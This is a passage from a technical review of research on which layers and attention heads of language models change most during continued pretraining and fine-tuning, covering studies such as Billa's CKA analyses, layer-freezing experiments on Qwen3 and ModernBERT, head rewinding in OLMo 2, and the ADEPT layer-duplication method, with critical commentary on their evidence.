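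Some of the set-ups favoured this outcome. In 38 runs Billa froze the lower half of the layers, which makes a positive slope very likely. In another 38, which he calls standard, he gave lower layers a smaller learning rate than higher ones. The uneven rate seems to have had little effect, though. Fitting the same line to his next-token runs with a uniform rate gives slopes of about 0.22 for OPT-125m and 0.13 for Pythia-160m, compared with 0.21 and 0.13 in the standard set-up.

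The runs closest to continued pretraining kept the models' original objective, which for text generators is next-token prediction. In the OPT family, the slope for these runs was between 0.179 and 0.219 at four sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. In the Pythia family, it was between 0.131 and 0.174 from 160 million to 6.9 billion. The pattern therefore doesn't appear to weaken in larger models. However, the two largest models in each family were trained with LoRA because of memory limits, so the evidence from training every weight covers only models up to 1.4 billion parameters.

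The slopes hide differences in shape, which the distances themselves show. These are the Procrustes distances after next-token training in the standard set-up:

| Relative depth | OPT-125m | GPT-2 medium | CodeGen-350M | Pythia-160m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.081 | 0.155 | 0.114 |
| 0.25 | 0.022 | 0.045 | 0.164 | 0.120 |
| 0.40 | 0.023 | 0.049 | 0.174 | 0.088 |
| 0.60 | 0.038 | 0.068 | 0.201 | 0.094 |
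| 0.75 | 0.057 | 0.105 | 0.254 | 0.124 |
| 0.90 | 0.075 | 0.147 | 0.320 | 0.160 |
| 1.00 | 0.278 | 0.795 | 0.430 | 0.278 |

CodeGen best fits the view that change grows towards the output. In OPT and GPT-2, change is small through most of the network and rises sharply at the last layer. GPT-2 and Pythia change more at one tenth of their depth than at two fifths, which slightly favours the two-ends view. The fitted line slopes upwards in all four models, so an upward slope alone is not enough to distinguish these shapes.

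Billa puts the last layer's share of the total change at 42% in BERT-base and 99% in GPT-2 (his table has 41% and 98%). These figures are averages over all objectives, and the total is the sum over only the seven measured depths. They also depend on measuring change with CKA. For next-token training of GPT-2, the last layer's share is about 99% by CKA but only 62% by Procrustes distance. If a few strong directions dominate GPT-2's inner layers and stay in place, CKA will show almost no change there. The last layer's large share could also come partly from the normalisation these models apply after their last block, if the final measurement was taken after that step.

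The training objective affected the steepness of the slope. Billa estimated each objective's distance from the pretraining objective by comparing their gradients at the model's last layer before any further training. In eight of the nine models, more distant objectives tended to give steeper slopes. The steepest slopes mostly came from next-sentence prediction and from contrastive objectives, which train a model to give similar vectors to two versions of the same sentence. Continuing the original objective has a distance of zero by definition, and its slope was the lowest or close to the lowest in most models. Studies of fine-tuning may therefore overstate how strongly continued pretraining concentrates change near the output.

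### Equalising the size of the updates

Training computes gradients backwards from the loss, so the signal that reaches an early layer has passed through all the layers above it. If the signal weakens along the way, later layers will receive larger updates and change more, even when the new text doesn't particularly require it. Billa used the AdamW optimiser, which divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. That should remove some of the imbalance, but it doesn't guarantee updates of equal size relative to each layer's weights.

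His equal-step control does guarantee this. Before each training step he saved a copy of the weights, and then he let AdamW make its usual update. For each layer he measured the size of the update, ‖ΔW‖, and the size of the old weights, ‖W_old‖, and rescaled the update:

W_new = W_old + (0.001 · ‖W_old‖ / ‖ΔW‖) · ΔW

With this control, every layer moves by 0.1% of its own norm at each step, in the direction of its AdamW update. For a layer with a norm of 100, an AdamW update of size 0.5 is reduced to 0.1. For a layer with a norm of 50, an update of 0.01 is increased to 0.05. If larger updates in later layers fully explained the slope, it should disappear under this control.

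The results for next-token training differed between models:

| Model | Block type | Ordinary slope | Equal-step slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| OPT-1.3B | Sequential | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Parallel | 0.174 | 0.265 |

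Among the smaller models, the slope became steeper in OPT and GPT-2, shrank by about two fifths in CodeGen and disappeared in Pythia. BERT-base, which was still trained with its masked objective, kept most of its slope (0.265 before, 0.238 after), although its equal-step run made one pass through the data instead of three.

Billa relates the split among the smaller models to the order of operations inside a block. The MLP's input includes the output of that block's attention in a sequential block, but not in a parallel block like Pythia's. He suggests that sequential blocks develop roles that differ more by depth, so change concentrates in the last layers even when all layers take equal steps. Parallel blocks write to the residual stream more independently, which might spread the change across layers. He presents this explanation as consistent with the data but not demonstrated.

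The larger models are evidence against it. At 1.3–1.4 billion parameters, the parallel model had a steeper equal-step slope than the sequential model. The abstract describes this as the distinction narrowing, but the order reversed, as the appendix acknowledges. There is only one model of each type at that size, and the two families also differ in their training data, so block type may not be the relevant difference. The before-and-after comparison is also harder to interpret for these two models because the ordinary runs used batches of 8 sentences and the equal-step runs used an effective batch of 32.

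The abstract also overstates the results for the smaller models. It says that parallel-block models keep their slope for causal-language-modelling objectives, but among the next-token runs only CodeGen kept its slope. Pythia-160m's slope was zero to three decimal places.

Pythia changed unevenly under the equal-step control, even though its slope was zero. Its Procrustes distance was 0.373 at one tenth of the depth, rose to 0.956 at two fifths and fell to 0.479 at the last layer. A straight line can't represent this hump in the middle. Billa chose the 0.1% step to produce about as much total change as ordinary training, but at two fifths of Pythia's depth it produced eleven times as much (0.956 compared with 0.088). It is therefore hard to know how much of the hump comes from equalising the steps and how much from changing these layers far more than ordinary training does.

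The control also equalises only the size of each step, not the total distance travelled, so a layer whose steps keep pointing the same way will end up further from its starting point than one whose steps cancel out. Even if measured change still increases towards the output under this control, that does not prove that later layers needed to change more, because a layer's activations also reflect changes in all the layers below it.

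Step size could explain the whole slope for Pythia-160m, but the results rule it out as a complete explanation for OPT and GPT-2. Because the explanation doesn't hold consistently even among small models of similar size, it is a poor basis for predicting what a much larger model will do.

### Supervised fine-tuning in larger models

The same tendency appears in models of up to 32 billion parameters after supervised fine-tuning. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared the released base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo 2 at four sizes. In the 32-billion-parameter model, CKA between the two versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then dropped to about 0.94 in the last layer. The average activation also shifted little until the last five layers, where the shift grew more than tenfold.

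Zhao and colleagues also measured weight change in a separate fine-tuning run. In the 13-billion-parameter model, it was about 0.05 in the early layers, began to rise after the midpoint and reached just over 0.10 in the last layer. So the weights, as well as the activations, changed more towards the output. They measured absolute change, and only in the attention matrices. The relative change would rise less steeply if the later matrices were larger to begin with, and the MLPs might show a different pattern.

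They give the same explanation that Billa tested, that the training signal is strongest at the output and weakens as it passes back through the earlier layers. They didn't run a control like his, so their results can't show whether the last layers needed to change more or merely received larger updates.

In another test, they predicted the next token directly from each layer's activations. On exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, accuracy in the 32-billion-parameter model stayed below 0.05 for the first 50 layers, then rose above 0.60 before falling to 0.52 at the last layer. The late rise fits the idea that the last layers turn an internal representation into specific words. However, these figures show where a prediction becomes readable in the activations, which doesn't measure how much a layer changed during training.

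Zhao and colleagues then swapped blocks of layers between the base and fine-tuned models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, replacing the first fifth of the layers lowered the MMLU score by 0.001, replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. They interpret these results, and similar ones from other benchmarks, as an inverted U. Without an estimate of chance variation, differences this small cannot support any ranking of layers. MMLU is also a weak test here because it mainly measures knowledge, while the fine-tuning aimed to teach the model to follow instructions.

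Their training experiments are more informative. They divided each model into five equal segments and added LoRA adapters to selected segments, keeping the number of trainable parameters nearly constant. On school mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.375 with adapters in a single inner segment and 0.28 with adapters in every layer. Adapters in only the last segment did poorly, even though its layers had changed most when all layers were free to change. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.135 with them, compared with 0.19 with adapters in every layer.

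A similar contrast appears in Billa's own data. He continued pretraining BERT-base on its masked language modelling objective with adapters in only a few layers. Putting them in the layers with the largest measured change gave a final loss of 2.440, while putting them in randomly chosen layers gave 2.305. Adapters in every layer gave the lowest loss, 2.257.

The profile also depends on the measure. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, trained all the weights of four text-generating models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. CKA showed the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the network. But the profile of changes in attention patterns, meaning how much each token draws on the tokens before it, varied with the task and the model.

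### From short runs to billions of tokens

Billa's next-token runs were very short. The training set held 475,000 sentences from Wikipedia, each cut off at 128 tokens, and the text-generating models trained on it once. That is at most 61 million tokens, about a twentieth of what Owodunni and Kumar used to train Llama on a single language. BERT and Pythia had already trained on English Wikipedia, so the text was not new to them.

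A model that continues training on familiar text may need to do little more than adjust its predictions to the style and length of the new samples, and the last layers can probably do much of that alone. Billa tested this by training only the layers nearest the output and adding more until the loss came within 5% of the loss from full training. The last two of 24 layers were enough for Mamba on next-token prediction, while BERT needed the last six of 12 on its masked objective. These runs lasted only 2,000 steps, and because the text was so familiar, the loss may not have started far above that threshold.

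Unfamiliar text gives a model more to learn, such as new words, facts and grammar. In Merchant's experiments, the changes from parsing, the task that depended most on sentence structure, extended furthest down into BERT. Training on a new language or field might also change the lower layers. Longer training might let slower changes in the early and middle layers catch up with a fast initial adjustment at the output, although none of these experiments tracks the change in each layer over a long run.

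The closest test at a realistic scale is *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), which midtrained seven base models of 3 to 24 billion parameters on about 27 billion tokens, more than 400 times as many as in Billa's runs. The data combined general web text with mathematics, code and science, and included worked solutions and chat data. Midtraining changed more than 90% of the weights, while the reinforcement learning that followed changed about 5%.

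That count measures how widespread the change was, but not how large it was in any layer. In the CKA results of Runwal and colleagues, which bear more directly on depth, the output layer shifted most, but the pattern across layers depended on the model and on the text used to probe it. This supports the idea that the output end changes most in longer training too. It gives much less support to the idea that change can be expected to rise steadily towards the output in any model.

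Midtraining can also reduce the change caused by later fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned small Pythia models on code, after first midtraining some of them on code. At every size they tested, the final layer changed less during fine-tuning in the midtrained models. Midtraining may already have made some of the late-layer adjustment that fine-tuning on code requires. This fits Billa's finding that steepness tends to increase with the distance between old and new objectives, although here the training text differed rather than the objective.

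Even if change peaks at the output, changes in other layers can also be important. In Ahuja and Blevins' multilingual Gemma model, the middle layers may well have changed less than the output layers, yet restoring the middle layers recovered the most reading comprehension.

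## The view that early layers absorb the new material

Two 2026 studies argue that the early layers matter most in continued pretraining, and both tested this by freezing part of the network. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*, trained a small Qwen model on Chinese web text. The model got better exam scores when they trained only its early half than when they trained only its late half or all of it. Touchent and de la Clergerie found a training schedule that helped a model gain more from French medical text, but most of the extra gain disappeared when they froze the first eight layers.

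### Two diagnostics for choosing layers

Wu and colleagues wanted a rule for developers who can't afford to train a whole model and must decide which layers to freeze. Their tool, LayerTracer, takes two measurements from a pretrained model before any further training. They applied it to Qwen3 models of 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters, using 500 short prompts about word pairs such as opposites. In one prompt, the model sees the examples "hot->Cold, big-Small" and has to continue "cold->".

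The measurement they call Task Particle looks for the layers where the answer emerges. The "answer" is whichever token the model finally ranks highest, whether or not it is correct. Applying the output head after each layer l, as in the logit lens, gives a probability P(l) for that token. The relative shift at each layer is

shift(l) = |P(l) − P(l−1)| / (P(l) + 0.000001)

A rise from 0.02 to 0.10 gives a shift of 0.8, while a rise from 0.80 to 0.90 gives about 0.11. In all three models, the large shifts were mostly in the late layers, where the researchers think the model carries out the task.

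The other measurement, Layer-wise Sensitivity, tests how much the prediction depends on the examples in the prompt. The researchers set the vectors at the example positions to zero after layer l, leave the query's vectors alone and run the remaining layers. They then compare the new prediction q with the original prediction p, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(l) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = ½(p + q)

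KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. JS is 0 when the two predictions are identical. A layer's sensitivity is the relative jump from the layer before it:

sensitivity(l) = |JS(l) − JS(l−1)| / (JS(l−1) + 0.000001)

The largest jumps occurred in the early layers. The researchers found both patterns again in the Mamba-based Nemotron-12B. They concluded that developers should preserve the late layers, because they carry out the task, and train the early layers, because they are sensitive and therefore adaptable.

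The conclusion doesn't follow from the measurements, because Wu and colleagues erased activations and didn't measure weight change in any layer. The sensitivity pattern also has a simpler explanation. The model can use the examples to answer the query only after attention has copied information from them to the query's position. Erasing the examples before that point removes information the model still needs, while erasing them later does little harm. In the prompt above, the examples already contain the answer, "hot". The early jumps may only show which layers read the examples.

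The Task Particle results are also hard to interpret for early layers. The output head was trained on the last layer's vectors, so it may decode earlier ones inaccurately. If the answer's probability at an early layer is far below one in a million, the constant in the denominator keeps the shift close to zero, even if the probability grows tenfold.

### Training one half on Chinese text

The training experiment is more direct evidence. Wu and colleagues continued pretraining Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 28 layers according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). They used about 262 billion tokens from a Chinese web corpus that Wang, Zhang and colleagues filtered for quality in *CCI3.0-HQ* (2024). One run trained every layer, one trained only the first 14, and one trained only the last 14. All three used the same data, learning rate and number of training steps.

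They tested the models on C-Eval and CMMLU, two sets of four-option Chinese exam questions. In each cell below, the left score comes from a short generated answer and the right score from the probabilities of the answer letters.

| Layers trained | C-Eval (%) | CMMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26.62 / 26.32 | 25.11 / 25.27 |
| Early half | 29.40 / 29.55 | 28.25 / 28.42 |
| Late half | 25.39 / 25.55 | 25.17 / 25.61 |

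Training the early half gave the best result on both exams under both scoring methods. The paper describes late-half training as clearly worse than full training on both exams, but the late-half model scored slightly higher on CMMLU. The paper also reports that early-half training beat late-half training by a relative average of 15.72% across both exams. That figure matches the C-Eval scores alone, and including CMMLU lowers it to about 13.7%.

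Guessing would score about 25%, so full training and late-half training left the model at roughly chance level. The early-half model scored three to five points above chance, a margin small enough that it could come from a preference for one answer letter. In *Adapting Qwen3 to Tajik from 0.6B to 8B* (2026), the same 0.6-billion-parameter base model scored 30.9% on a four-option Tajik reading test after training, but it gave the same letter on 55% of the questions. The researchers saw no evidence that it understood the questions, even though it had become much better at predicting Tajik text. Their 8-billion-parameter model improved on the reading test after continued pretraining, so results from the smallest Qwen3 model may not apply to larger ones.

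Wu and colleagues' tables also omit the base model's scores before the new training. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives them as 54.68% on C-Eval and 53.29% on CMMLU. *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report* (2025) lists similar scores for Qwen3-0.6B, 57.03% and 52.36%. The scores in both reports are about 25 points higher than the best scores in the experiment.

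The published scores aren't directly comparable, because Chen, Wang and colleagues put five solved examples in each prompt, while Wu and colleagues gave none. Without examples, a base model may not produce the kind of answer required. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though. The post-trained version of Qwen3-0.6B scored about 44% on both exams without examples, although it could reason in writing before answering, which probably helped.

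Most likely, all three runs damaged the model, and training the early half damaged it least. If so, the experiment shows an advantage of leaving the late half alone, but not that the early half absorbed new knowledge. There may have been little new knowledge to absorb, because Qwen3 had already been trained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, more than a hundred times as much text as the new corpus.

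Sample outputs from the experiment also suggest damage. Given a sentence that calls Beijing the capital of China and then asks about Shanghai, the late-half model produced a vague passage about changes in China and the world. The early-half model continued that Shanghai was the capital of China after 1949. On a similar prompt, it called New York the capital of the United States. The paper presents both early-half outputs as good cases because they are more coherent and stay closer to the prompt.

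The early-half run ended with the lowest training loss, followed by full training and then the late-half run. This is puzzling because full training could leave the late layers where they were, so it should be able to do at least as well as early-half training. The shared learning rate may have suited full training poorly, in which case the comparison partly reflects the choice of learning rate.

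It is also unclear how much the scores would vary between training runs. The paper reports a standard deviation of zero over five repetitions, but these repeated a deterministic evaluation of the same finished models, so the results had to be identical.

Even a reliable advantage for the early half wouldn't establish that the earliest layers were responsible. Layers 10–14 belong to the middle third of a 28-layer network, and they were trained along with the first nine. Wu and colleagues trained models with only this midpoint split. For other splits, they calculated a score that rewards training sensitive layers and freezing layers where the answer emerges:

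S = (sensitivity in trained layers − sensitivity in frozen layers) + (shift in frozen layers − shift in trained layers)

Each term in the score is an average of normalised values. The score was 0.004 for training the first third of the network, 0.138 for the first half and 0.392 for the first two thirds, which gives almost no support to training only the first third. The score also can't confirm the diagnostics, because it is based on the same measurements.

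Qwen3-0.6B also ties its embeddings to its output head, so if the early-half run trained the embeddings, it changed the output head too.

The researchers also built two 550-million-parameter hybrids, each half Qwen3 layers and half Mamba-based Nemotron layers. The hybrid with Qwen3 layers in its late half scored 29.73% on C-Eval using letter probabilities, compared with 25.49% for the one with Qwen3 layers in its early half. This result could help developers who combine layers from different models, but joining two architectures changes much more than the choice of layers to train. The paper also describes the second hybrid inconsistently. A table lists its late half as trained, but in the text its early Qwen3 layers were trained and its late Nemotron layers were frozen.

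### A detour through causal training

Touchent and de la Clergerie worked with ModernBERT, an encoder, and its French counterpart, ModernCamemBERT. They switched from the usual masked objective to causal training (next-token prediction) and then back, which they call a detour.

In the main French experiment, a 22-layer model with about 150 million parameters was trained causally on 10 billion tokens and then with masking on another billion. Most of the text came from medical articles, guidelines and theses; the rest included clinical cases, drug leaflets and synthetic questions and answers. A comparison model was trained on the same data with masking throughout.

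After fine-tuning on eight medical tasks, including classifying diagnoses and finding medical terms in text, the detour model had an average F1 of 61.6, compared with 58.9 for the model trained with masking throughout and 56.7 for the base model. F1 combines the share of correct items a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100.

The benefit was smaller in English, between 0.3 and 0.8 points depending on model size and the amount of training. Touchent and de la Clergerie suggest that the English base model had probably already been trained on medical text, whereas the French one had been trained on general web text without medical sources. This would fit the idea that changes to early layers are useful when the material is new, but the English and French experiments also used different training mixes and test tasks.

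### Dividing change by seed noise

To find out which layers the causal phase had affected, the researchers compared the finished models using linear CKA. For each layer, they calculated

r = [1 − CKA(C, M₁)] / [1 − CKA(M₂, M₁)]

C contains the detour model's activations at that layer, and M₁ and M₂ contain those of the two seed-noise control runs, which trained only with masking. The ratio was between 5 and 44 in layers 0–7 and close to 1 in higher layers.

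Raw divergence (1 − CKA), by contrast, was large in the middle and late layers, both between the detour and masked models and between the two masked models. Over the whole network, it was about 56.5% between the detour and masked models, but changing only the seed produced 49.7%, so most of the raw difference can't be attributed to the causal phase.

The ratio removes that noise, but it makes effects in noisy layers harder to see. Since 1 − CKA can't exceed 1, a ratio of 44 is possible only if the seed noise is below about 0.023. A layer with seed noise of 0.7 can't have a ratio above about 1.4, however much the causal phase affects it. A ratio near 1 in the middle and late layers therefore means that no effect stood out from the noise, not that there was none. The noise estimate also comes from a single pair of models.

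Touchent and de la Clergerie report that both objectives changed every layer relative to the base model, and changed the middle and late layers heavily. This raw result suggests that the early layers are not the ones that change most in continued pretraining. It is broadly compatible with Billa's finding that change increases towards the output.

The difference persisted even when the researchers extended the final masked phase until it was almost as long as the causal phase. After the first 1.5 billion tokens, the overall divergence stayed within 0.6 percentage points. The divergence was larger, at 67.2%, in a 350-million-parameter French model, but that model also trained on 2.5 times as many tokens, so its size may not be the only reason.

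They attribute the effect on early layers to the amount of feedback. In causal training the model predicts a token at every position, while in masked training it predicts only the hidden tokens, here 30% in the main phase and 15% in the final phase. But the temporary switch to causal training also changes which tokens each position can use, since causal attention blocks all tokens to the right. Causal training with the loss calculated at only 30% of positions would help separate the two explanations.

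### Freezing and transplanting layers

The researchers next froze blocks of layers in the French model to test whether these changes were needed for the benefit.

| Training on medical text | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 56.7 |
| Masked throughout | 58.9 |
| Detour | 61.6 |
| Detour, layers 0–7 frozen in the causal phase | 59.3 |
| Detour, layers 8–14 frozen in the causal phase | 61.2 |
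| Detour, layers 0–7 frozen in the final masked phase | 61.2 |

Freezing the early layers during the causal phase removed most of the detour's advantage, while freezing the middle layers removed little. This is good evidence that the early layers needed to change in that phase. The paper makes the slightly stronger claim that freezing the early layers removes the benefit entirely. It bases this on a test that found no significant difference between the model with frozen early layers and the one trained with masking throughout (p = 0.25), which doesn't prove that the two are equal.

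The later layers seem able to absorb a good deal of the medical material without much help from changes in the early ones. With layers 0–7 frozen during the causal phase, the model still ended 2.6 points above the base model, slightly more than half of the full detour's 4.9-point gain. Some of those 2.6 points may have come from the final masked phase, when the early layers could change again.

Two further runs would make the result easier to interpret. One would freeze layers 15–21, which might be just as necessary as layers 0–7. The other would freeze the early layers of the model trained with masking throughout. If that model also lost about 2 points, the early layers would be important for learning medical text in general, not just for the benefit of switching objectives.

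Touchent and de la Clergerie also tried to transfer the benefit after training. They copied groups of layers from the detour model into the masked model and tested the hybrids on DiaMED, a set of French clinical cases. They trained only a simple classifier on top, so the scores were lower than after fine-tuning. The detour model scored 39.9 and the masked model scored 32.8.

| Layers copied from the detour model | Change in F1 | Share of the 7.1-point gap |
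|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | −0.9 | −12% |
| 8–14 | +2.5 | +35% |
| 15–21 | −0.4 | −6% |

Copying the early layers transferred none of the benefit, even though those layers had needed to change during training. Copying the middle layers transferred about a third of it, although freezing them had done little harm. One explanation is that the middle layers had adapted to the early layers' new output and so contained part of the improvement by the end of training. When the middle layers were frozen, other layers could have adapted instead.

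The researchers think the early layers failed to transfer because they did not match the masked model's later layers. This is plausible, since even two masked models with different seeds encoded the same texts quite differently above layer 7. The results come from one task and three seeds, so the small negative values may be due to chance. Copying the masked model's early layers into the detour model would test whether the finished detour model depends on its own early layers.

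### From encoders to text generators

The detour experiment isolates the effect of changing the training objective. The detour and masked models trained on the same medical text, so comparing them largely cancels out any change the text caused in both. Text generators usually keep the causal objective throughout continued pretraining, so this effect usually doesn't apply to them. The models tested are also small encoders, with at most 350 million parameters, and the freezing results come from the smaller French model.

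As a control, the researchers tried the opposite detour on Gemma-3 270M. They trained it with masking on 10 billion tokens, then returned to its original causal objective for another billion. The remaining divergence was 26.3%, compared with 67.2% for the 350-million-parameter encoder. The researchers suggest that causal training erases earlier changes more effectively because it gives feedback at every position. But the models differ in family, language and pretraining data, and the researchers call the comparison exploratory. They also didn't freeze layers in Gemma, so it is unknown whether its early layers are needed in the same way.

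If early layers change because feedback is frequent, ordinary continued pretraining of a text generator should affect them too. Billa's next-token runs don't show especially large changes there, but they were short and used familiar text. The large early-layer ratios therefore may not apply to models such as Llama or Qwen.

In both studies, the models did better when the early layers could change, even though neither study found the largest raw change there. Wu and colleagues didn't measure raw change, and their low scores make the benefit uncertain. The medical experiment gives stronger evidence that changes in early layers can be necessary even when middle and late layers diverge heavily. Salim and colleagues also found, in their Javanese experiments, that training layers near the input was important for comprehension. A developer who froze the early layers because they had changed least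 in an earlier run could therefore lose part of the benefit of training.

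## The view that change sits in particular middle layers and attention heads

In most continued pretraining on mathematics, code or medicine, unlike in the Swahili and Tibetan experiments, the model already handles the language. The script stays the same and most words are familiar, so the layers at both ends of the network should need to change less. Most of the change might then occur in the components that deal with the new subject, such as a few middle layers or particular attention heads, and depth alone would be a poor way to locate them.

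There is fairly good evidence that attention heads in the same layer change by very different amounts. The evidence that change is concentrated in particular middle layers is weaker, because it comes mostly from fine-tuned chat models and from pretraining from random weights.

### Directions change, strengths stay

In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on mathematics, code, instructions with answers, and web text similar to the original pretraining data. Most runs lasted 20 billion tokens, but those of the 13-billion-parameter model lasted 10 billion.

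They split each weight matrix by singular value decomposition, W = UΣVᵀ. The singular vectors are the columns of V, which are the input directions the matrix responds to, and the columns of U, which are the output directions it produces. The singular values, on the diagonal of Σ, measure how strongly each input direction is connected to its output direction.

Continued pretraining barely changed the singular values but rotated many of the singular vectors. To test whether the small changes in the values mattered, the researchers restored the original values in the mathematics-trained model while keeping its new vectors. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed the same.

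A matrix can change considerably in this way without becoming larger or smaller. Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has singular values 3 and 1, and training turns both output directions by 10 degrees. Its norm is √(3² + 1²) = √10 before and after. But the norm of the difference between the old and new matrices, ‖ΔW‖, is 2 · sin(5°) · √10, or about 0.55, which is a relative weight change of 17%. A researcher who compared only the norms of the two matrices would miss this change.

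The singular vectors that rotated most belonged to narrow peaks in the distribution of singular values, where many values are almost equal. Borodin and colleagues conclude that adaptation happens mainly at these peaks. Another possible explanation is that when two singular values are nearly equal, a tiny change to the matrix can rotate their vectors by a large angle. Vectors at the peaks would therefore rotate a lot even if training had made only small random changes to the whole matrix. The measurements account for vectors that swap places, but not for vectors that blend into each other.

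### Differences between heads in one layer

Measuring the weight changes directly avoids this problem. These changes also varied widely between heads in the same layer. Some heads changed a lot on every kind of text, while others changed mainly on one kind. In their conference slides, Borodin and colleagues say that a small subset of heads accounts for most of the change, though they don't give the share.

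The MLPs still changed more in later layers, whatever the training text. This agrees with the view that change grows towards the output, at least in absolute terms, since the researchers did not divide the change by the size of the original weights. For attention, a layer's average change is a poor guide to how much any one of its heads changed.

Both patterns depended on how long the model had already trained. In a 1-billion-parameter model, changes were spread fairly evenly across heads after only 20 billion tokens of pretraining, but after 4 trillion tokens some heads clearly changed more than others. Experiments on small, lightly trained models may therefore not show a pattern that is clear in the models people use.

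The code run adds little evidence because it raised the 1-billion-parameter model's success rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, only from 4% to 9%, and because the comparisons between heads cover mathematics, instructions and web text but not code.

### Restoring the old heads

To find out which heads needed to change, the researchers restored some of them to their weights from before continued pretraining. This "rewinding" is layer swapping on a smaller scale. It copies back the four matrices of each restored head and leaves the rest of the trained model, including the MLPs, unchanged.

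They needed an order in which to rewind the heads, and web text gave them a reference. A head that changes as much on web text as on mathematics is probably not learning mathematics in particular. Each head received the score

s = scaled change on mathematics − scaled change on web text

where the scaling sets the least changed head to 0 and the most changed head to 1. A head that changed most in both runs scores 1 − 1 = 0. One with 0.8 on mathematics and 0.1 on web text scores 0.7. They rewound the heads with the lowest scores first, so some heads with very large changes went early.

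The 7-billion-parameter model has 1,024 heads. Rewinding about 15% of them raised GSM8K accuracy by up to 4%, and rewinding up to 60% caused no significant loss. The slides also show a case where the gain was 2% and only up to 25% of heads could be rewound without significant loss. The gains are probably a little optimistic, because each is the best point on a curve measured on the same benchmark.

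The researchers also compared ways of ranking the heads. For each ranking, they rewound heads from the top and then from the bottom, and measured the area between the two GSM8K curves. A larger area means the ranking better separates the changes that help from those that don't.

| Ranking of heads | 1B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on GSM8K of rewinding each head alone | 19.1 | 5.0 |
| Weight change, mathematics minus web text | 11.0 | 6.0 |
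| Weight change on mathematics only | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Random order | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Weight change did better than the paper suggests when it describes the simple measures as roughly comparable to a random order. In the larger model, weight change did nearly as well as the score that subtracts web text, and in the smaller model it did about half as well.

The change also became more redundant as model size increased. For each matrix, the researchers split ΔW into its singular directions and discarded the weakest. Discarding 30% of the directions lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K by about a tenth, but the 7-billion-parameter model could lose 50% and the 13-billion-parameter model 70% without a measurable drop.

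One result in the appendix complicates the case for attention heads. The researchers repeated the rewinding on the 32-billion-parameter model that OLMo's developers had released after their own continued pretraining. Accuracy rose by up to 3.6%, and even with every head rewound it was still higher than the fully trained model's. So none of the changes in that model's heads were necessary for its mathematics score. The model's improvement must have come from the parts that stayed trained, chiefly the MLPs, which had changed more in layers closer to the output.

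Attention heads still matter in some cases. In the 1-billion-parameter model with little pretraining, GSM8K accuracy quickly collapsed when the heads were rewound. Tran and colleagues also found that attention mattered in language adaptation, where a model has to learn a new word order. But in large, well-trained models, many heads seem to change during mathematics training without contributing to the result. All of these models are from the OLMo 2 family and were trained with the same optimiser, so results may differ in other families.

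### Choosing layers by their function

If a layer's position is a poor guide, a developer could test what each layer does before deciding where to train. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *ADEPT* on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and on Llama 3 with 8 billion. They wanted to add mathematical or medical knowledge without the models losing general ability.

They ran each model on a collection of general knowledge and instruction texts in English and Chinese, skipping one layer at a time. A layer's importance is the resulting increase in loss:

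I(l) = loss without layer l − loss of the complete model

The method then duplicates the least important layers. It sets the output matrices in each copy to zero, so before training the copies add nothing to the residual stream and the enlarged model behaves exactly like the original. Training updates only the copies, which make up about 15% of the parameters.

Within a copy, the components learn at different speeds. The researchers estimate each component's importance from the product of its weights and their gradients, and set

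learning rate = 2 · (1 − importance) · base rate.

A component with an importance of 0.9 is trained at a fifth of the base learning rate, and one with an importance of 0.1 at 1.8 times the base rate. The importance scores are recomputed during training.

The table shows some results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. MMLU measures general knowledge, and MedQA consists of medical exam questions. "Evenly spaced new layers" refers to an earlier method, LLaMA-Pro, which also trains only added layers but doesn't choose their positions by importance.

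| Training | GSM8K | MMLU after mathematics | MedQA | MMLU after medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 69.98 | 76.94 | 66.30 | 76.94 |
| All weights | 80.21 | 74.90 | 67.24 | 74.06 |
| Evenly spaced new layers | 80.97 | 76.16 | 66.77 | 76.58 |
| ADEPT | 83.87 | 76.80 | 69.24 | 76.77 |

Zhang and colleagues report that ADEPT outperforms training all the weights, with average gains of up to 5.76% on general benchmarks and 5.58% on mathematics and medicine, in less than half the training time. Part of the advantage arises because full training can make the model worse. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, full training on mathematics lowered GSM8K accuracy from 57.62% to 51.86%, while ADEPT raised it to 70.51%.

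It is less clear that choosing the right layers produced these gains. One test compared copying the least important layers with adding evenly spaced copies, training both versions on medical text at ordinary learning rates. In the smaller Qwen3, copying the least important layers did better on two of five benchmarks and worse on three. MedQA accuracy, for example, was 49.23%, compared with 50.43% for even spacing. In Llama 3, copying the least important layers was ahead by more than 3 points on both Chinese medical benchmarks. The choice of layers may therefore help, but not reliably.

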